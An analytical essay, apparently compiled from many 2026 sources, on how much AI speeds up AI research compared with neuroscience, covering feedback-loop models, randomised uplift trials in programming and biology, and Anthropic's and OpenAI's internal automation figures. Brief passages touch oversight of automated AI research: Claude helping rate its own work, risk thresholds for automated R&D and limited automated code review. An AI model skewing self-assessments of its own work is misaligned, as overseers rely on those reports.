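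The threefold gain also might not last if the chip supply halted. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while training runs keep growing, so with fixed compute, ability would eventually stop improving no matter how many algorithms AI researchers discovered. But labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they could afford large runs. If chips became scarce, labs would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

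Better AI can also bring in money to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop together with the loops through research in different sectors. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. But the simulation starts from full automation, which pre-transformative tools by definition don't provide. The revenue loop also depends on factories and power stations, so it is probably slower than the software loop.

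AI research might come to resemble neuroscience if further progress requires new concepts drawn from raw data. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. AI systems would have to test new concepts against the physical world, and experiments on chemical reactions and living organisms take time. Genewein and colleagues say this could limit AI progress to the rate of empirical science. They present it as an open possibility, and the recent pace of AI progress shows no sign of it yet.

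### The same graph for neuroscience

The graph for neuroscience has one node for brain data (maps and recordings) and another for the rate at which neuroscientists add to it. An arrow runs from AI ability to that rate because AI tools trace neurons and write analysis code. But brain data has almost no effect on the rate or on AI ability. A finished map of a piece of mouse cortex doesn't make the next mouse grow faster or speed up a microscope, and AI developers need very little brain data to build better models. Neuroscience therefore gets most of its gains from AI progress that happens elsewhere.

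Neuroscience can still accelerate without a feedback loop of its own. Suppose that AI ability doubles every year, and that a 1 per cent rise in it speeds up the collection of brain data by 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that the direct effect of existing data on further collection is 0.3, as for algorithmic efficiency in the earlier example. In the long run, brain data will double 0.2/(1 − 0.3) times a year, or once every three and a half years. If AI ability started to double every six months, brain data would eventually double every 21 months, though it would still grow less than a third as fast as AI ability.

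The calculation assumes that further improvements in AI will speed up neuroscience as much as they do now. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones who wrote with Tonetti), shows why they probably won't. Its model applies to any research field in which a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. A 1 per cent improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1 per cent times their share of the budget. When the tasks are complements, this share shrinks as machines improve, because the machines' tasks become cheaper and the laboratory spends the savings on the tasks that need people.

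If σ is ½, machines can do a share s of the tasks, and they are k times as cost-effective at them as people, Jones's model gives

speed-up = 1 / (s/√k + 1 − s)².

The table applies this to the shares from the two invented projects, 20 per cent for neuroscience and 55 per cent for machine learning.

| AI's cost advantage (k) | Speed-up with 20% of tasks | Speed-up with 55% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
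| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| unlimited | 1.56 | 4.9 |

When AI improves from a hundredfold advantage to a thousandfold one, neuroscience research speeds up by about 3 per cent and machine learning research by about 17 per cent. Further progress in AI adds almost nothing to neuroscience unless AI also takes over more of its tasks. Raising AI's share of those tasks from 20 to 40 per cent at a hundredfold advantage would bring the speed-up to 2.4, more than unlimited improvement in AI could achieve with the original share. The speed-up in machine learning also has a ceiling, and the feedback loop weakens near it. But this ceiling is higher, and until research gets close to it, each gain also helps produce the next one.

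How much AI speeds up neuroscience also depends on which AI abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow ability, so AI research could accelerate while the tools that other people use improved at their old pace, or more slowly if better algorithms added less and less to broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

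Neuroscience has both kinds of task. A program that traces neurons can compare its output with tracings that people have already corrected, so even a narrow acceleration would probably improve it. There is no such check for deciding which experiment to do next, or whether a model of a brain has the right internal processes. With a narrow acceleration, the graph's arrow from AI research to neuroscience would therefore grow stronger for data analysis and stay much the same for experimental design.

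### Loops inside neuroscience

Neuroscience has some feedback loops of its own. In tracing, for example, each neuron that people proofread can serve as training data for the next tracing model, which makes fewer errors and leaves less to proofread. Suppose that proofreading accounts for 40 per cent of the cost of a map, and that 1 per cent more proofread data cuts the cost of proofreading by 0.5 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the direct effect of 0.3 gives 0.5, well below the threshold. The loop also weakens as proofreading gets cheaper. Once proofreading costs a tenth as much, slicing and imaging make up most of the cost of a map, proofreading accounts for only about 6 per cent, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.03.

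Simulated experiments create another feedback loop. A digital twin, a network trained to predict how a particular animal's neurons will respond, lets neuroscientists try thousands of images on the computer and show the animal only the most informative ones. The new recordings improve the twin, which then helps choose the next images. This could matter more than better tracing, because it reduces the number of slow experiments. But a twin is reliable only for situations similar to those it learned from, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that computers can simulate new organisms precisely over long periods. Neuroscientists would still need real recordings to find out where the twin is wrong.

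Such a loop can't run faster than its experiments. Under Burtsev's limit, if the reproduction number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, an improvement's effect can grow at most fourfold a year. If each cycle took nine years, as MICrONS did, the effect could grow only 8 per cent a year. Ordinary recording studies take weeks, so a loop that relied on them could run much faster than one that needed a new wiring map each time. Loops that run mostly on computers are faster than loops through living animals, but they affect a smaller and shrinking part of the work. All the strengths given here for neuroscience are guesses, since the published estimates cover AI, chess programs and older industries.

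The feedback loop could also run through both fields. Burtsev shows that several laboratories, each below the threshold, can cross it together if improvements pass between them. His model concerns AI laboratories, but it can also be applied to AI research and neuroscience as two groups. Suppose that AI research has a reproduction number of 0.6 and neuroscience 0.3, and that improvements pass from AI to neuroscience with a strength of 0.5. If nothing passes back, the combined number is 0.6, the same as for AI research alone. If findings about the brain help AI developers with a strength of 0.05, the combined number is 0.67. At a strength of 0.5 it is 0.97, just below the threshold. Brain research that fed back into AI would therefore also speed up neuroscience, but only through faster progress in de novo AI.

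## Randomised trials of AI help in programming and in the biology laboratory

The calculations so far have mostly used invented speed-ups. Randomised trials can measure real ones, at least for single steps. Because chance decides who may use an AI tool, the people with and without it should not differ systematically. Programmers have taken part in several such trials, but trials in biology laboratories are rare and mostly tiny.

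### Experienced developers on their own code

METR ran the best-known programming trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided for each task whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

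The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), which is a step speed-up of 1/1.19, or 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning specialists, whom METR paid for accurate forecasts, had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

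Screen recordings show that the developers with AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, but they spent more than the time saved on writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, probably because the AI could add less to what they already knew. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew a lot about them that was not documented. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects. Much machine learning research code is small and new, so the trial may be a poor guide to that field, even for the models of early 2025.

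METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits it cut the time by 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These are speed-ups by factors of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals for the change in time include zero.

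METR considers the new data unreliable and the estimates probably too low. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

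A trial can miss most of the speed-up from AI if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no speed-up.

### Smaller tasks and weaker understanding

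AI did better in trials where the programmers had no long history with the code. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises one in which freelancers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a very basic web server 56 per cent faster than those without it (95 per cent interval 21 to 89). Becker and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more. But a developer can complete more tasks by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before randomisation.

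Some of the time AI saves may be lost later. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computing students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then extended their programs using only the chatbot, those who had used the agent did little better than the rest, although they started from better code.

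Weaker understanding probably matters more in neuroscience than in machine learning, because a neuroscientist who misunderstands an analysis script may get a plausible result and have no automatic score to reveal the error.

### Machine learning research work

There appears to be no randomised trial of machine learning researchers doing their own research. The closest is a small experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Five of its authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce published results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each person's papers were randomly assigned to one method or the other. Attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long as those with the agent, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly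 1.6 to 2.7. The true gain is probably larger, since five attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit and none with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it, so human effort fell by more than elapsed time.

The five evaluators were testing their own hypothesis, and they had no independent check that a reproduced result was correct. Reproducing a paper also means running code that somebody has already written. The agent helped most with installing software, finding the right scripts and running them. Neuroscientists who analyse data need the same help, so this speed-up might well be similar in the two fields, though neither they nor machine learning researchers spend most of a project on these tasks.

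### How fast researchers feel

Surveys give much larger speed-ups than trials. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers for the value of the work were only between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. This may be because people use AI for tasks they would not have done by hand, such as building an interactive chart of their data, which AI makes much faster but which add little to the project.

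Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. Both figures could be right, since they concern different people and different quantities. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

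METR (2026) separately used transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on the true gain because they cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent. Companies often base their own figures for engineers' productivity on self-reports.

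### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

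The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and its 95 per cent interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

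They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with the AI models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. But people with the AI models also got further through almost every stage of the tasks, which also suggests that the models helped.

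The clearest effect on time was in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing. The group with the models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The models can't make cells grow faster, so they probably saved time mainly by preventing failures. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time on the other tasks.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things. The software developers in METR's first trial, by contrast, still believed that AI had helped them after it had slowed them down, perhaps because lost programming time is harder to notice than a dead cell culture.

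A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), gave five employees without laboratory experience OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five others the internet alone. Three of the five with o1 completed a three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the others. The paper gives totals of four and three after two attempts, but it reports only one further success in the group without o1, which would make that group's total two. Either way, the groups were too small to show much about o1's effect. Participants also complained that o1's long answers slowed them down, and an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

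### Trained biologists and neuroscientists

No published randomised trial appears to have tested AI help for trained biologists at the bench, or for neuroscientists in any part of their work. A trial of biology tasks on a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also recruited novices. The closest evidence on trained people comes from *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, in which four doctors and a pharmacist did desk work, copying data out of six papers on infectious diseases. They took 27.5 minutes on average with a language model and 34.5 without it. After adjustment for the person and the paper, the model saved 7.9 minutes, but the interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 saved, so the result could be due to chance.

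Laboratories have also reported AI agents that direct robotic equipment, but such reports lack a randomised comparison with trained staff working without the agents.

### Why the two sets of results give no ratio

A comparison of the two fields depends on which programming result is used. Dividing the biology result of 1.42 by Nadgir and colleagues' 2.11 gives 0.7, which suggests that AI helps biology less. Dividing it by the 1.22 from METR's returning developers gives 1.2, and dividing it by the 0.84 from METR's first trial gives 1.7, which both suggest that AI helps biology more. Including the interval around 1.42 widens the range to about 0.4 to 3.1.

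The 1.42 is the ratio of the chances of success within a limited time, not a speed-up, and how it relates to speed depends on how hard the task is. Suppose everyone in a group has the same chance of finishing on any given day. If 90 per cent finish by the deadline without AI and 99 per cent with it, the ratio of success rates is only 1.1, although people with AI finish at twice the rate. If the shares are 5 and 10 per cent, the ratio of success rates is 2 and the ratio of speeds is almost the same. Speeds can't be compared for someone who could never finish without AI.

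The results of AI trials in both programming and biology are usually called "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify what a study measured or how.

The participants also differed in experience. METR's developers knew their projects thoroughly, while Hong and colleagues' participants had very little laboratory experience. In programming, beginners have tended to gain more from AI, so a trial with novices might overstate what trained biologists would gain. But Hong and colleagues suggest that experts could ask better questions and notice wrong answers, in which case the trial understates their gain. Without a trial on trained biologists, it is unclear which effect is larger.

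The trials also used different AI models. METR's first trial used models from early 2025, Hong and colleagues' participants used models from the middle of that year, and Nadgir and colleagues used GPT-5.4. No laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models. A ratio between their results would therefore reflect differences between generations of AI as well as between the fields.

### A matched trial

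A trial that measured the ratio would give the same AI tools to trained researchers in both fields over the same months. Let T be the number of calendar days a project takes. The analysis would fit

log T = baseline + β × AI + θ × (AI in neuroscience) + error,

where the baseline allows for the person and the expected length of the project, "AI" is 1 for projects with the tools and 0 for the rest, and "AI in neuroscience" is 1 only for neuroscience projects with the tools. The speed-up is e^(−β) in machine learning and e^(−β−θ) in neuroscience. Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−θ), the ratio that matters for an emulation-first strategy if these projects resemble the work that leads to emulation and to de novo AI.

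*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for randomising within many fields at once. In 2024, the researchers emailed preprint authors AI-written feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints, chosen at random within each of 150 fields. The feedback raised the number of revisions in the next month by 12.55 per cent, or 0.005 revisions per paper. The trial measured revisions, not speed, and with about 200 papers in an average field it could hardly have detected a difference between two fields.

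A matched trial should use small but complete projects, such as testing one change to a small machine learning model or one prediction about how mouse neurons respond to images. Someone other than the participants should choose the projects, so that nobody can hold back the ones they want to do with AI. Judges who don't know which group a project is in would decide whether it had answered its question. Projects that miss the deadline should stay in the analysis as unfinished, since dropping them would hide failures that AI might prevent.

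Many researchers would refuse to work without AI but might accept an older model. A trial that gave the control group one would measure what newer AI adds, which is arguably more useful for forecasting, but it would miss what the older model already contributes.

The main obstacle to a trial comparing the two fields is the number of projects it would need. Judging by METR's intervals, a task typically takes between about half and twice as long as expected. If research projects vary as much, detecting a 1.5-fold difference between the fields' speed-ups with 80 per cent probability would take about 370 projects, half of them in neuroscience. That is four times as many as it would take to detect a 1.5-fold speed-up in one field alone. At six weeks each, the neuroscience projects would take more than 20 years of researchers' time, and they would also need animals and microscopes. Having each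 researcher do some projects with AI and some without would reduce the number, though a researcher who has used the tools may work differently afterwards.

A cheaper trial would cover only the computer work, such as reproducing an analysis from published data, and estimate the overall speedup from the result and each step's share of the calendar time. If AI made this work 2.11 times faster in both fields, the hypothetical machine learning project described earlier would speed up 1.41-fold and the hypothetical neuroscience project 1.12-fold, a neuroscience-to-machine-learning ratio of about 0.8. But this trial would not measure any time that AI saved by preventing failed experiments, which seems to be how it helped the novices with their cell cultures.

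## Measurements of AI's share in AI research

Randomised trials time people on single tasks, so they can't show whether a whole laboratory is getting faster. AI companies can observe all of their own research, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures about it. They choose what to count and do most of the counting themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from it before publication.

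### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its software fails to recognise some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated. The figure covers lines that reach production, whereas the public estimate of 90 per cent or more by Anthropic's leaders also covers scripts and experimental code.

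The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, has newer figures. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. It also states that no third party has verified several of the company's internal metrics. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the counts themselves are probably accurate.

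The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is hard to interpret because the first figure describes the typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a great deal. The second figure is also hard to reconcile with Claude's share of the code. If engineers contribute 45 times as much code and Claude writes 90 per cent of it, the remaining 10 per cent is still 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more, so either Claude's share is nearer 98 per cent or other programs generate most of the rest.

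More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes improved its systems but didn't save it four years of work.

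Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gains have also risen. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff compared their output with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated an average gain of about twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

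### The R&D Automation Index

AI's share of code leaves out everything researchers do besides programming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026, meant to cover the rest. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

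Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Many tasks may therefore have been just short of AL4 in February, and a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to AL4 at about the same time.

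Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic's researchers sampled 20 per cent of activities each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. The researchers also compared the results with a set of tasks from January and found no increase in entirely new work done by people. If staff had moved to tasks that AI can't do, an index based on an old list of tasks would overstate Claude's share.

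Claude helped to rate its own work, so its judgement affects the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The company plans to let independent internal evaluators monitor the index. Until they do, a change in the rating model, or in how thoroughly staff record their work, could shift the figure without any change in the research.

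The index records who does the work, not how long it takes, so even a perfectly measured index would not give a speed-up. If the 26 per cent is a share of research time and the work Claude leads now takes no time, then by Amdahl's law research would be at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times faster. If the roughly 64 per cent of work at AL3 also took half as long as before, the speed-up would be about 2.4, but the index would be the same.

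### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases the claim on its own measurements.

The most relevant of these measurements is how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each session, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates in several groups generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 per cent of these tasks, for example, they would finish fewer than 30 per cent without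 help. Four to eight hours is also well short of the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which fits poorly with the company's account of rising success.

OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. This is less than it sounds, since one agent running day and night would log three such workdays every day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

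OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of tasks in AI research to sort the text its agents produced. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output. Although both companies used Epoch's work, their figures can't be compared, because Anthropic's index measures how much of a task AI does, while OpenAI's breakdown shows how its agents' text is divided among tasks.

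The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown considerably since 2025, so the increase can't be due to agents alone. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and compute may become a tighter limit.

### Tests on research tasks

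Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. As in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, people had set the goal and the scoring method in advance.

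In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom and asked them how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was zero if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

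Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

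Outside researchers have tried to test AI agents on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at producing a result that an expert accepts. This is roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's figures on interventions and Anthropic's on choosing the next step.

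METR's time horizons compare models over a longer period. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR's own table of January 2026 gives about an hour for Sonnet 3.7. The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

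METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, was at least 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what METR's present tasks can measure. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, its horizon lies beyond the longest ones, and with so few failures, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. Horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up after early 2026. They also measure ability rather than speed. If a model completed 16-hour tasks half the time, someone would still have to spend time finding out which attempts had failed.

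### The pace of development as a whole

None of these figures directly measures how fast a company's models are improving, but Anthropic addressed this in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it released with the model in September 2026. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

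METR then made its own estimate from inside the company, using a method described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

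METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

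Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. According to thezvi, adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and with only public models one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate.

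METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it, with other factors probably contributing in late 2025. If both the 1.9 figure and the 80 per cent estimate are right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the overall speed-up in AI research, but it covers only one company and relies on METR's judgement of AI's share. No neuroscience institute appears to have published an equivalent.

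Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the support for them. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that many of its conclusions match his own, and he promises a report with the company's own analysis.

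In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagree about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR finds plausible. Which of them is right may depend on whether the pace is 1.5 or 2, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is wider than that difference.

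### From a 52-fold gain to a doubling

Anthropic and METR report gains that become much smaller as they move from a single exercise to the company's progress as a whole.

| What increased | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude's edits (April 2026) | about 52 times | the starting program |
| Code per engineer (July to September 2026) | over 45 times | 2024 average |
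| Staff members' own estimate of their output (October 2026) | about 12 times | the same work without AI |
| Rate at which benchmark scores rise (since October 2025) | 1.9 times | earlier Anthropic models |

The 52-fold gain measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster Claude works than a person, so it isn't a step speed-up. It also depends on how inefficient the program was at the start. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, and its engineers have presumably removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the software that trains its large models. The gains from Mythos Preview and Opus 4 can still be meaningfully compared with each other, because both models began with the same program.

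Even if AI did make one step of research 52 times faster, a project that spends 10 per cent of its time on that step would become only 1.11 times faster. The step would need to take 51 per cent of the time for the whole project to go twice as fast. Optimising code inside a well-defined experiment is surely a smaller part of AI research than that. It is also the kind of task AI does best, because the program either passes the checks or fails them, and its speed can be timed.

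The other steps then hold up the work. As Claude writes more code, Anthropic's engineers can't review it fast enough, and the company now has far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, so people still have a reason to review the code. Experiments also need chips, however quickly an agent writes them. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

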